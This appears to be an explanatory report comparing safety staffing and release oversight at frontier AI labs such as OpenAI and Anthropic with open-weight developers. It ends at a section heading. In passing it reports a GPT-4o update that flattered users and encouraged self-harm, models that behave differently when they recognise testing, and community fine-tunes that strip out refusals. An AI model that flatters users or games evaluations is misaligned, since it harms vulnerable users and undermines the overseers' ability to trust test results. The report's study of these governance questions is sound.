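# Safety staff and oversight bodies in frontier AI labs, compared with the open-source ecosystem

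## Frontier labs, open models and the parts of safety governance

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. These models write text and code, answer questions and, increasingly, carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. The best-known frontier labs are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies keep their leading models on their own servers and sell access to them. Other developers publish their models, so anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and alter them.

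Safety governance means the people, rules and decision rights by which a developer finds risks in its models and decides whether to train, use or release them. How a developer releases a model affects who tests it, who trains it to refuse some requests, and who can step in when something goes wrong. Frontier labs employ safety staff, whose main job is testing, aligning or safeguarding models, but their numbers vary widely between labs. Many of these labs also have an internal body that is supposed to check release decisions. Openly published models, especially those that volunteers modify, usually come with less testing and fewer limits on behaviour.

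### How a model gets from training to release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a synthesis prepared with help from more than 100 experts, divides development into six stages: collecting data, pre-training, post-training, building the model into a product, release, and monitoring afterwards. Every stage involves safety work, but different people do it at different stages.

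In pre-training, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples of text and images through the model for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This gradually adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly its internal parts act on one another. Most of what the model knows comes from this stage, so the safety work here is largely filtering harmful material from the training set, which falls to the data teams. This work matters more than it may seem, because knowledge is hard to remove once a model has absorbed it, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*.

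Pre-training produces a base model, which continues text and has few fixed limits. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant by showing it worked examples and rewarding the answers that human raters prefer. Alignment training is the part of post-training that aims to make the model follow intended values and limits, including refusing some requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a July 2026 model, gives a fairly typical account. The company trained the model towards a "constitution", a document describing the values it should act on, and hired crowd workers through outside platforms to choose between answers, evaluate safety and attack the model with hostile prompts. These workers also do safety work, but a head count of Anthropic's own employees would miss them.

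The next step is the dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether the model could materially help with severe harm such as a biological or cyber attack. A model may refuse to do something it is able to do, so Anthropic also keeps a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards. When its staff tested whether Opus 5 could run a political influence campaign alone, the ordinary version refused, while the helpful-only version tried and fell well short. Evaluators repeat such tests on successive snapshots of the model during training. They use automated question sets, red teams (people who play the attacker), and uplift trials, which measure how much better people do at a task with the model than without it. Anthropic ran most of the Opus 5 evaluations itself, and outside groups such as the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran some.

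The amount of testing varies by model. Anthropic (2026) reports on its Transparency Hub that it used only automated tests to assess the chemical and biological abilities of Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model released in October 2026, because the model is not at the frontier. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them and behave differently, which makes a clean result weaker evidence of safety.

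A safety framework is a published policy that sets out what should follow from a result. It names dangerous capabilities, thresholds and the safeguards required at each threshold. Safeguards here means anything that limits harmful use or behaviour, including trained refusals, filters and account monitoring. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, lists twelve companies with such a framework. Anthropic's framework has a threshold called CB-1 for models that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic admits that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether Opus 5 crossed this threshold. It chose to treat the model as if it had, and applied real-time filters, controls on who may bypass them,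 a bounty for people who find weaknesses, and security against theft of the weights. It also judged that the model did not reach CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons.

Both decisions depended on people's judgement as well as test scores, so it matters who takes part in making them. According to Bengio and colleagues, there is no established mechanism for validating a developer's decision to accept a risk before release.

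When a lab releases a model, it publishes a system card (or model card), which reports the model's properties, tests and known risks. Anthropic also issues periodic Risk Reports that cover all its models together and can revise earlier assessments. In July 2026, the Opus 5 card put the risk from the model acting in unintended ways at "very low". In August, after disclosures about how models had behaved during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic raised its general estimate to "low". Other staff watch for misuse, close accounts and adjust the filters, which they can do only while the model runs on the company's machines.

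### Research, product safety, advice and decisions

The term "safety team" covers at least four things, and a company can be strong in one and have almost nothing in another.

Research teams work on methods for training a model towards intended values, reading its internal workings and designing tests it cannot game. Product-safety teams, often called "safeguards" or "trust and safety", write the usage policy, build the filters and deal with abuse. Most definitions of safety staff include both groups, but neither necessarily has any say over a launch. A researcher who finds something alarming in a model may still have to persuade a manager to delay its release.

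An internal oversight body is any committee, council, officer or trust, inside or attached to a company, that reviews safety decisions. Some of these bodies only give advice, which the company can ignore, while others can approve or block a step, at least on paper. A body's name doesn't reliably show which kind it is. For example, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews *and approves* the threat models (accounts of how severe harm could come about) from which the company derives its thresholds, according to the passage of OpenAI's framework that METR reproduces.

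The same caution applies to ethics boards. An ethics board is usually a group, often of outsiders, that advises a company but cannot bind it. It tends to cover a broad range of questions, such as fairness, surveillance and which customers to serve. A safety committee usually consists of insiders and has a narrower task: it compares the evidence on a particular model with the framework's thresholds and decides whether the safeguards suffice. Whatever it is called, a body is advisory if a launch it objects to goes ahead unless an executive chooses otherwise. The labels can also overlap, as they do at the chipmaker NVIDIA. Its framework scores models by risk from MR1 to MR5. At MR5, as Bengio and colleagues summarise it, an independent committee, such as NVIDIA's AI ethics committee, should approve a detailed risk assessment.

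All twelve frameworks on METR's list address accountability, but METR counts even a stated intention to set up oversight. Nine of the twelve give conditions for halting a release, and eight give them for halting development.

### Open-weight, open-source, and who publishes

An open-weight model has trained weights that anyone can download, run and change. An open-source model, in the strict sense, also comes with the code and data information needed to study and rebuild it. News reports and many companies use "open source" for both. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) prefer "open-weight" for most current releases because these leave out the training data or the full code. They point to the Open Source Initiative, which oversees the term's use in software and whose definition of open-source AI keeps the stricter standard. Meta's Llama models don't meet that standard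 because Meta withholds the training code and its licence restricts use.

The weights matter most for safety because anyone who has them can change how the model behaves. Licence terms matter less. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese military users adapted a Meta model although its licence forbade it.

Three rather different groups publish open models, and much of the muddle in arguments about "open-source safety" comes from lumping them together.

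- **Companies that release weights.** DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published its R1 model in January 2025, and it performed comparably to OpenAI's o1 on a number of benchmarks. Alibaba (with its Qwen models) and Z.ai (GLM) are also Chinese; Mistral is French. These are commercial developers with large training runs, and in size and method they resemble frontier labs more than they resemble volunteers.
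- **Non-profit research groups.** EleutherAI, which began as a volunteer collective, built the Pile, a public training dataset that later fed into Meta's first LLaMA, among others. Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, publishes its OLMo models together with their data and code. Groups like these come closest to open source in the strict sense, and their models are usually well behind the frontier.
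- **Individuals who modify released models.** Someone downloads a Qwen or Llama model, retrains it, merges it with another or edits its weights, and uploads the result to Hugging Face, the main public repository for models. The result is a community-modified model. Plenty of these have harmless purposes, such as support for a minority language or help with medical notes. Others exist to strip out refusals, and uploaders often label them "uncensored" or "abliterated"; Casper and colleagues speak of thousands of text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

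Frontier labs and open developers also overlap. OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. Meta, Cohere and NVIDIA publish weights and appear on METR's list of companies with a safety framework. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and Mistral also publish weights but are not on the list. Companies missing from the list may still have made other commitments. Mistral has signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which covers risk management, and 17 Chinese companies made a separate set of pledges in December 2024.

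Since January 2026, the best open models have been an average of four months behind the best closed models overall, according to *Open-weight models*, a running page from the research group Epoch AI. Its newest estimate for cyber capabilities, from October 2026, is a gap of six to seven months. The overall gap may be a little larger than four months. *How far behind are open models*, which compares public benchmarks with privately held ones, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

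### What changes when the weights are public

Two OpenAI releases show the difference. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and outside evaluation found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version for everyone who used the service. Casper and colleagues compare this with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. If a similar fault had turned up in that model, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and asked people to switch, but it could not have changed the copies they had already downloaded.

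The developer also can't see how a model is used once it runs on someone else's computer. A lab that serves a model from its own machines can vet customers, look for patterns of abuse and cut people off. Users who run a model themselves can easily switch off filters that sit outside it. Refusals trained into the weights last longer, but further training can undo them, sometimes by accident, such as when a user only wants a better legal assistant. Hugging Face can take a model down, which deters casual users, but a determined person will find another copy.

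Some open models are too large for most people to run on their own hardware. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, estimate that the chips needed to run Llama 3.1 405B, a large Meta model, cost at least $200,000 even at reduced precision, whereas small models trained to imitate DeepSeek's R1 fit on a personal computer. People who can't afford the chips can rent a server or use a company that hosts the model. The hosting company can monitor and filter its own traffic, which gives it, rather than the developer, some control, but only over use of the model on its own service.

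Developers therefore have more reason to do safety work before release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that they should analyse the risks of open release separately, instead of borrowing tests designed for closed models, because they cannot revise their training choices once the weights are out. Filtering the training data looks like one of the better options. Bengio and colleagues report a finding that it resists malicious retraining ten times more effectively than defences added later. But Casper and colleagues find it more durable for whole fields of technical knowledge than for tendencies such as refusing, and one attempt to apply it to gpt-oss did not work.

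In return, outsiders can inspect the model, test it without the developer's permission, publish what they find and keep the same version for as long as they like. DeepSeek's release of R1 let independent researchers do safety work on a nearly frontier-level model, which they could otherwise have done only on a lab's terms. When more people examine a model, someone is more likely to find a flaw, but that is not guaranteed, and nobody can make every user install the fix.

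### Kinds of evidence, and the question each can answer

Staff counts measure how many people a company assigns to safety, under a stated definition, but not whether anyone listens to them. Company documents show what a developer has promised and whom it has named to make decisions, and system cards show what it chose to report about its tests. It is harder to establish whether developers do what they promised, because outside assessments of compliance remain limited and no standard external audit exists, as Bengio and colleagues note.

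Case histories come closer to showing how much power a safety body has, because the outcome of a clash with management shows how much it had at the time. But the public mostly hears of such clashes through leaks, resignations and official inquiries, so there may be no public record of a committee that quietly delayed a bad launch or of one that approved everything.

For open models, studies of repositories such as Hugging Face can show how many uploads come with a model card or test results. These studies measure only what the uploader wrote down, so a careful developer with a thin card looks the same as a careless one. Experiments measure more directly how a particular model behaves on a particular set of prompts before and after someone modifies it. They don't measure how many people use the modified version or for what. For open-weight models, the number of users is often unknown because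 copies spread without any central record.

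## Counts of safety staff in the labs

The large labs don't publish how many people they employ on safety. The available figures come from outsiders' estimates and a few questionnaire answers, and two figures for the same company can differ by a factor of three, largely because sources define safety staff differently. The labs are also hiring so quickly that a figure for safety staff's share of the workforce can be badly wrong a year later.

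### Estimates of the number of people

*Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026), a Bloomberg column from March, looks at how many safety staff work at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The labs declined to give Olson figures, so she asked Glass.ai, a London business-intelligence firm, to work them out from public sources. The column, which also ran in Mint as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, reports that Glass.ai found 373 people working full time on making AI safe and trustworthy among more than 11,000 employees, or at most 3.4%.

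Glass.ai crawled LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources for anyone doing safety-related work. This included people who align models with human values, keep the tools secure or try to stop chatbots from harming users' mental health. It also included staff with generic titles such as "member of technical staff", fellows on temporary contracts and participants in bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws. Bug bounty participants usually don't work for the company, let alone full time, so the 373 probably includes some people who aren't among the 11,000. But Olson accepts that a search of public data also misses some safety staff, and it presumably misses those whose profiles don't mention safety.

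OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told her that the estimates were too low, and again declined to supply their own. Anthropic said that safety was part of the work of all its key teams, and that the estimate of 119 for the company "materially understates" how many people there spend their days reducing risks from advanced AI. The count may well be low, but for safety staff to make up even 10% of the four workforces, there would have to be 1,100 of them, and Glass.ai would have missed two out of every three. That seems a lot for a search wide enough to include bug-bounty participants, although nobody can rule it out without the labs' own figures.

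The *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly rating of AI companies by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, draws partly on a questionnaire that used a tighter definition of safety staff. The institute asked each company about teams that focus mainly on technical safety research, such as dangerous-capability evaluations or the study of models' internal workings. It asked companies to separate immediate product safety from longer-term research and to give an approximate number of full-time-equivalent researchers and engineers, counting each person once.

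Only Z.ai gave a number of safety staff in its questionnaire response, "10+", and even that doesn't quite answer the question. The company described the work of its Safety Center as immediate product safety: preventing jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's limits), building classifiers and running online controls. It did not mention longer-term research. OpenAI named two leaders, one for safety systems and one for alignment, and listed eight subteams and projects. Anthropic listed its alignment, interpretability, red-team and safeguards groups "and more". Meta named two teams. Google DeepMind returned the questionnaire, but the published table doesn't include an answer from it to this question. xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral didn't return the questionnaire.

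The narrowest count comes from a September 2025 estimate of the AI safety field's growth. It lists 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, all clearly rounded guesses. The author inferred these numbers from the labs' research agendas and published output, and included only teams that worked full time on technical safety or interpretability. For the wider field, the author found organisations with an AI search tool and estimated each one's staff from its website. The field's total came to about 600 full-time equivalents in technical work and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy, up from 300 and 100 in 2022.

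Readers disagreed about whether the total was too high or too low. One argued that it left out people at universities and elsewhere who do safety work without calling it that, and expected this undercounting to outweigh any overcounting. A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought the institute's own entry was too high, since it listed 25 people and perhaps only a quarter of them worked on governing very advanced AI. Another reader was surprised at how small the Anthropic and DeepMind figures were, and the author conceded that they might be too low. The list also includes Apart Research twice, with 10 people in one entry and 40 in the other. The total gives a rough idea of the field's size, but the individual entries are less reliable.

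Still, the estimate helps gauge how much of the world's safety work happens inside the labs. The three labs have 85 of the roughly 620 technical staff, or about one in seven. Replacing those 85 with Glass.ai's 373 raises the labs' share to about 41%, though this is only a rough check because the two counts use different definitions. Some people outside the labs also test the labs' models, and counts of lab employees leave them out. In its answers to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI lists METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute among its outside evaluators. In the field estimate, these three organisations have 100 technical staff between them.

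### One lab under several definitions

Anthropic is the easiest lab to use as an example because it has filed a prospectus for a stock-market listing. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* gives revenue of $33 billion for the first nine months of 2026, and revenue per employee of $6.6 million over the latest twelve months. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 5,000 employees. The true number is somewhat higher because the twelve months also include the last quarter of 2025, but 5,000 is close enough for this example.

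| Who counts as safety staff | People | Share of 5,000 employees |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time alignment and interpretability researchers | 40 | 0.8% |
| Glass.ai's count, which adds security and users' mental health | 119 | 2.4% |
| The same, plus an assumed 200 people in abuse monitoring and company security | 319 | 6.4% |

The 200 in the last row is an assumption, because Anthropic hasn't published a figure for these jobs. It is plausible for a company of this size with a large consumer product, and it makes the broadest share eight times the narrowest. Each row gives a defensible "share of staff who work on safety" for the same company. A person worried about losing control of future models would want the first, but it leaves out most of the people who deal with fraud or stolen weights.

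The number of employees matters almost as much. According to the same prospectus, revenue per employee was $1.4 million a year earlier, and revenue has since grown by 1,206%, which implies revenue of about $2.5 billion for the first nine months of 2025. These figures imply roughly 1,800 employees, or somewhat more, in autumn 2025. The count of 40 researchers dates from that autumn, so they were about 2.2% of the company. If the number of researchers had stayed at 40, their share would have dropped to 0.8% a year later. Anthropic has surely hired safety researchers since, so the real fall must be smaller. But if the research teams had grown by only 21% a year, the field estimate for technical safety as a whole, the share would still have fallen to about 1%.

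Glass.ai's count falls between the two dates. Anthropic's 119 safety staff made up between 2.4% and 6.6% of its workforce, depending on how much the company had grown by March 2026. The four-lab average of 3.4% is therefore little help in comparing Anthropic with the others. Safety teams can also grow while their share of staff shrinks, so a company that reports the growth and a critic who reports the shrinking share can both be right.

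### Job openings and publications

Companies publish their vacancies, which show where a workforce is heading. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, sorted the open roles at the leading labs in early March 2026. Sales and related jobs had become the largest category at both Anthropic and OpenAI, rising over a year from 17% to 31% of openings at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. Research made up 12% of openings at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. If the labs fill these jobs roughly in proportion, researchers, only some of whom work on safety, will probably become a smaller share of staff.

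Denain and Hutcheson don't give safety its own category, so their analysis can't show how many safety people the labs wanted. Their figures do suggest that OpenAI was advertising for at most about 50 safety researchers, even if all its research openings were in safety. Its 21 openings connected with designing its own chips made up 3% of its listings, which implies about 700 listings and therefore about 50 in research. OpenAI may have had more safety jobs in other categories, such as policy or engineering.

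Vacancies are weak evidence about existing staff, as Denain and Hutcheson point out. A team with 20 open roles could be large and expanding or might not exist yet, and a single advertisement for a research engineer can lead to ten hires or none. They also found that xAI had 27 openings for people who produce or label training data, while OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind had no dedicated roles of this kind and tend to outsource the work. A comparison of headcounts could therefore include xAI's labellers but would miss Anthropic's crowd workers. Epoch AI, which published the analysis, now archives Anthropic's and OpenAI's postings daily, according to its *Leading AI companies*, and researchers could use the archive to track safety vacancies over time.

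Research output is another proxy for staff numbers. Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog (going back to 2016), 86 from Anthropic's (to 2021) and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index (only to 2023). Finke gave each title to a Google language model, which estimated the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. He then rounded the safety probability to yes or no and fitted a curve over time for each company. The safety share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind and fell clearly at Anthropic.

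The fall in the safety share of Anthropic's publications surprised Finke, who concluded that its reputation as the safety company came mostly from the period around 2023. But the finding is weak, because his program had not searched Anthropic's separate alignment blog, where the company publishes much of its safety work. After a reader of the forum version of *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* pointed this out, Finke agreed that he would have to redo the analysis. Anthropic had also begun to publish much more about its products, which lowers the safety share even if the safety teams produce as much as before. The comparison between companies is also weak. DeepMind publishes a great deal of science unrelated to language models. The labs as a whole publish little of the work that makes their leading models more capable, so safety could make up a much larger share of their publications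 than of their work.

### OpenAI's departures since 2024

OpenAI seems to be the only lab with published figures for the same group of safety staff at two dates. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher there from 2022 to April 2024, recalled in an interview with Goldman (2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*) that about 30 people had been working on the safety of AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most economically valuable human work). He said only about 16 were left by August 2024. Those who left included John Schulman, a cofounder, as well as Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led a team for controlling future superhuman systems. OpenAI dissolved that team after Sutskever and Leike left.

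The loss of 14 out of 30, nearly half, covers only one group of OpenAI's safety staff. Kokotajlo said that other people at OpenAI worked on the safety of its current models, and that some of the remaining AGI researchers had moved to teams where they could do similar work. He was also a critic of the company and gave his figures from memory after leaving it. OpenAI didn't give Goldman a different number. A spokesperson said that the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that debate about the risks was crucial.

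The field estimate of 15 a year later is very close to Kokotajlo's 16, though his account may have influenced it. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) recommended that OpenAI "rebuild lost safety team capacity". The institute's main recommendations to OpenAI in July 2026 no longer include this. OpenAI may have rebuilt the capacity, or the reviewers may have shifted their attention to other concerns. OpenAI told Olson that it had large and growing teams working on safety, which is consistent with the eight subteams and projects in its survey answer.

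Departures continued in 2026. Chang (2026) reported in *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO* that one of OpenAI's top safety and policy executives would leave on 24 July, and that several former OpenAI employees had already gone to Anthropic. In October, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reported in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers in the same week that David Robinson resigned. Robinson had led the writing of the safety reports OpenAI published with each major launch.

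None of this gives a current headcount. Resignations by well-known researchers make the news and new hires usually don't, so a list of departures will make almost any lab seem to be losing its safety staff. Some departures are also moves between labs, and a researcher who goes from OpenAI to Anthropic leaves the total for the frontier labs unchanged. The roles of the people who left OpenAI are a better measure of its loss than their number, because a new hire could not quickly replace two team leaders, a cofounder or the lead writer of its safety reports.

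### Developers that publish their models

Z.ai's "10+" is the only figure that any developer of mainly open-weight models has given for its own safety staff. The field estimate gives outside guesses for two others, with 5 people in Meta's new alignment and safety group and 5 at EleutherAI. Meta has since named two teams in its survey answer, so its figure is probably out of date. Five full-time equivalents may be a sizeable part of EleutherAI, a small non-profit, but would be a tiny share of a company with thousands of employees.

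Nobody appears to have published a count for DeepSeek, Alibaba, Mistral, Ai2 or Hugging Face. None of the five is in the field estimate's list, and one of its readers suggested looking for missing people at Chinese research institutes. The Future of Life Institute says that Alibaba divides safety work between a team for its Qwen models and the company's security team, without giving numbers for either. A missing figure doesn't mean that a company has no safety staff. The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, but xAI is mainly a frontier lab.

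The contrast in safety staffing between frontier labs and open developers is less certain than it looks from the published counts. Glass.ai counted 119 safety staff at Anthropic using a wide search, while Z.ai reported "10+" as a minimum for technical staff in one department. Nobody has applied the same definition to both companies. Z.ai is unlikely to have as many safety staff as Anthropic, but the published numbers aren't comparable enough to show whether the gap is threefold or tenfold.

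Headcount is the wrong measure for individuals who modify models. Someone who retrains a Qwen model at home and uploads it has no employees, so their safety staff count is zero whether they carefully adapted the model for medical use or removed its refusals. Counts of a developer's employees also omit university researchers and hosting companies that test its open models, though these testers may be doing work that a frontier lab would assign to its own safety team.

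### Authority, computing and quality

A lab could double its safety staff without giving any of them more say over a launch. Former employees told Olson that they had rarely seen a lab hold back a model over safety concerns. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team until he quit in February 2026, wrote of constant "pressures to set aside what matters most", according to Mint. Robinson, who also held a senior safety job, wrote on leaving that the companies weren't being nearly careful enough and that the problem lay in their culture as well as in rules and laws. Any headcount would have included both of them. These people were unhappy enough to resign, so their views may not be typical.

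Safety researchers also need computing power, and none of the counts shows how much they get. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic had about 5,000 employees, so this came to about $2 million per employee in three months, much more than most of them can have earned. A small safety team with ample computing power might therefore get more done than a large one that has to wait for it. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to safety research, but within a year it had dissolved the team that was supposed to use it.

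The amount of work one person can do is also changing quickly. According to Mint, Anthropic says in its prospectus that its Claude models wrote 90% of the contributions to its code in September 2026, and that its average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. More code doesn't necessarily mean better safety research, but if safety teams use these tools as heavily as everyone else, the change in their size between 2024 and 2026 will be a less reliable guide to the change in their output.

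The size of a team is also a weak indicator of its quality. One person was the main author of Anthropic's 84-page constitution, as Olson notes with some disapproval. She also points out that a core team of about a dozen of DeepMind's roughly 4,000 staff did most of the protein-folding research that won its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, a Nobel Prize.

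## What company documents say about who can stop a release

Whether safety staff can delay a launch depends on whose approval the launch needs. The frontier labs explain this, with varying clarity, in their safety frameworks and in the legal agreements that govern their boards. A hypothetical case makes these documents easier to compare. A company is a week from launching a model when its testers find that the final version could help a team of experts develop a new kind of biological weapon. No earlier model could do this. The company has already announced the launch date, and a competitor plans to launch its own model a month later.

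The case is plausible. According to *Path to Astra*, OpenAI concluded on 1 September 2026, shortly before releasing its Astra model, that Astra had reached the most serious level on the company's scale for cyberattacks. A biological example is better for comparing OpenAI with Anthropic, because both have a threshold for novel biological weapons, while Anthropic's table of thresholds has no separate entry for cyberattacks.

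### OpenAI's advisory group and board committee

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels of dangerous capability. A High model makes an existing route to severe harm significantly riskier, and OpenAI must have safeguards before deploying it. A Critical model opens up a new route, and OpenAI must have safeguards during development too. The imagined model is Critical, since it could "enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector". When OpenAI wrote the framework, it had not yet specified safeguards for Critical models, and it must halt further development until it does.

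On paper, a launch stops if the model is at the Critical level, but OpenAI's executives decide whether it is. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal leaders from several parts of the company, first reviews the test results and safeguards. OpenAI said when it updated the framework that the group can recommend approving the launch, running more tests or strengthening the protections. The chief executive, or someone he designates, can reject that advice. They can also decide without the group, so it can't block a launch by withholding its advice.

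The group's members have good access to information, because they work at the company and see the evaluation reports, but they have much less independence. Under the 2023 version of the framework, the chief executive appointed them for one-year terms, according to *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*. The 2025 version leaves appointments with leadership and doesn't name the members. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI remove leadership's power to override the group. This would make the group's decisions binding, but its members would still depend on the chief executive to keep their seats. The change would achieve more if someone other than the chief executive appointed them.

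The group also depends on the staff who run the tests. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). A planned Frontier Risk Council of experienced cyber defenders would only advise (Coulton, 2025, *OpenAI*).

The Safety and Security Committee has more formal power than the advisory group. OpenAI formed it as a board committee in May 2024, and it oversees major model releases, according to OpenAI's (2025) update on its voluntary commitments. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was an original member but left in September 2024, when OpenAI announced that the committee would become independent and have authority to delay a launch over safety concerns. Peters, a reporter for The Verge, listed its members at the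 time as Zico Kolter, the chair and a professor at Carnegie Mellon University; Adam D'Angelo; Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency; and Nicole Seligman. All four were OpenAI directors, so the committee was independent of management but not of the board.

Under the framework, the board can reverse leadership's decision or require a different course, and the committee can demand reports. In the imagined case, Altman could reject the advisory group's recommendation to wait, and the board could overrule him. But the framework doesn't require the committee's approval for a release, so the release goes ahead if the committee's members are slow to act or accept leadership's account of the evidence.

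### The agreements with California and Delaware

The committee's legal position changed in October 2025, when OpenAI finished reorganising. Its business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove the corporation's directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, could have challenged the plan in court. They agreed not to oppose it in return for conditions, several of which concern the committee.

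Under those conditions, the committee belongs to the Foundation's board. It can require safety measures, including stopping a release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair sits on the Foundation's board but not the corporation's, though he can attend the corporation's board meetings and receive the information its directors get. When the corporation's directors decide a safety or security matter, they must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

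This is a stronger power than the framework alone provides. In the imagined case, the committee could stop the launch without having to establish that the model was Critical. OpenAI would also risk a dispute with two state governments if it took the power away, whereas it could quietly rewrite its own policy. The agreements do less to separate the people supervising the business from those running it. When the reorganisation took effect, nearly all the Foundation's directors also sat on the corporation's board.

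OpenAI announced a new version of its Preparedness Framework in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), but the latest published version seems to be version 2, from April 2025. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a blog post from November, describes a safety review that a model must pass at each stage, from training to internal use to public release. OpenAI's decisions at these stages "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the committee. If "may" is literal, the advisory group doesn't have to see every decision, but the wording could just be loose because it comes from a blog post rather than the framework.

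OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice (OpenAI, 2026). It has more legal weight than the *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI says remains the basis for its own approach. The *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers smaller harms, including the risk that a model contributes materially to a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

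The imagined model would fall under both. Under the governance framework, if a model's remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, OpenAI doesn't deploy it unless added measures reduce the risk enough. OpenAI also records why it considers the risk acceptable, drawing on the advisory group's recommendations. California can fine large developers up to $1 million each time they fail to follow their published frameworks, so OpenAI could be fined for a launch that ignored this rule. But OpenAI still judges what is acceptable, and a company that recorded a poor justification would be in a better position than one that recorded none.

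### Anthropic's two executives

Anthropic revised its framework several times in 2026, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. Under that version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the imagined model would cross the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The threshold applies when a well-resourced team could use a model in place of one of the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise have to recruit.

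Crossing the threshold doesn't automatically stop a launch. Anthropic promises to cover a wider set of uses with protections at least as strong as those it already has for known weapons, and to share its findings about the most worrying routes to a weapon with policymakers. It also recommends a higher standard for the whole industry, under which a developer should make a strong argument that its model won't make such a catastrophe significantly more likely, but says it can't commit to following that standard alone. Earlier versions of the policy contained a firmer pledge to pause.

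Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member designated to run the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with deployment or development. Jared Kaplan, a cofounder who was then also chief science officer, took the post of Responsible Scaling Officer in October 2024. The officer approves the relevant releases, proposes changes to the policy, decides how to interpret it and receives reports that someone has broken it. The officer therefore has better information and more direct power than any member of OpenAI's advisory group, but also has to check whether decisions he or she helped make followed the rules.

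Anthropic produces a Risk Report every three to six months. Company experts draft it, other staff criticise it, and the two executives approve it. The executives then send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a say over who sits on the board. The board and the trust therefore usually learn of the decision after the executives have made it.

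The exception concerns what Anthropic calls marginal risk. Suppose the imagined model is dangerous, but the competitor's model will soon offer much the same help. Amodei could argue that holding back would barely reduce the danger to the world and would leave less careful companies ahead. If this argument plays a major role in the decision to proceed, both the board and the trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report, so either could refuse. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, describes the condition more broadly, saying it applies when the decision rests partly on marginal risk. Under that wording, the trust could get a vote even if the argument played only a minor role.

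Under the policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer, rather than the trust, settles that question of interpretation. The officer is one of the two people whose decision the trust would be reviewing. An executive who wanted to avoid the vote could base the argument for release on safeguards and mention competitors only briefly. The board could object once it saw the report, but the model might already be public.

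The vote also applies only to the periodic Risk Report, not to the launch. If Anthropic publicly releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed, the policy requires it to publish a separate analysis of that model, but the approval rule, as written, doesn't cover that analysis. In the imagined case, with a week to go, the board and the trust might have no formal vote before the launch, even if Anthropic's whole argument was that a competitor was about to do the same.

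### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

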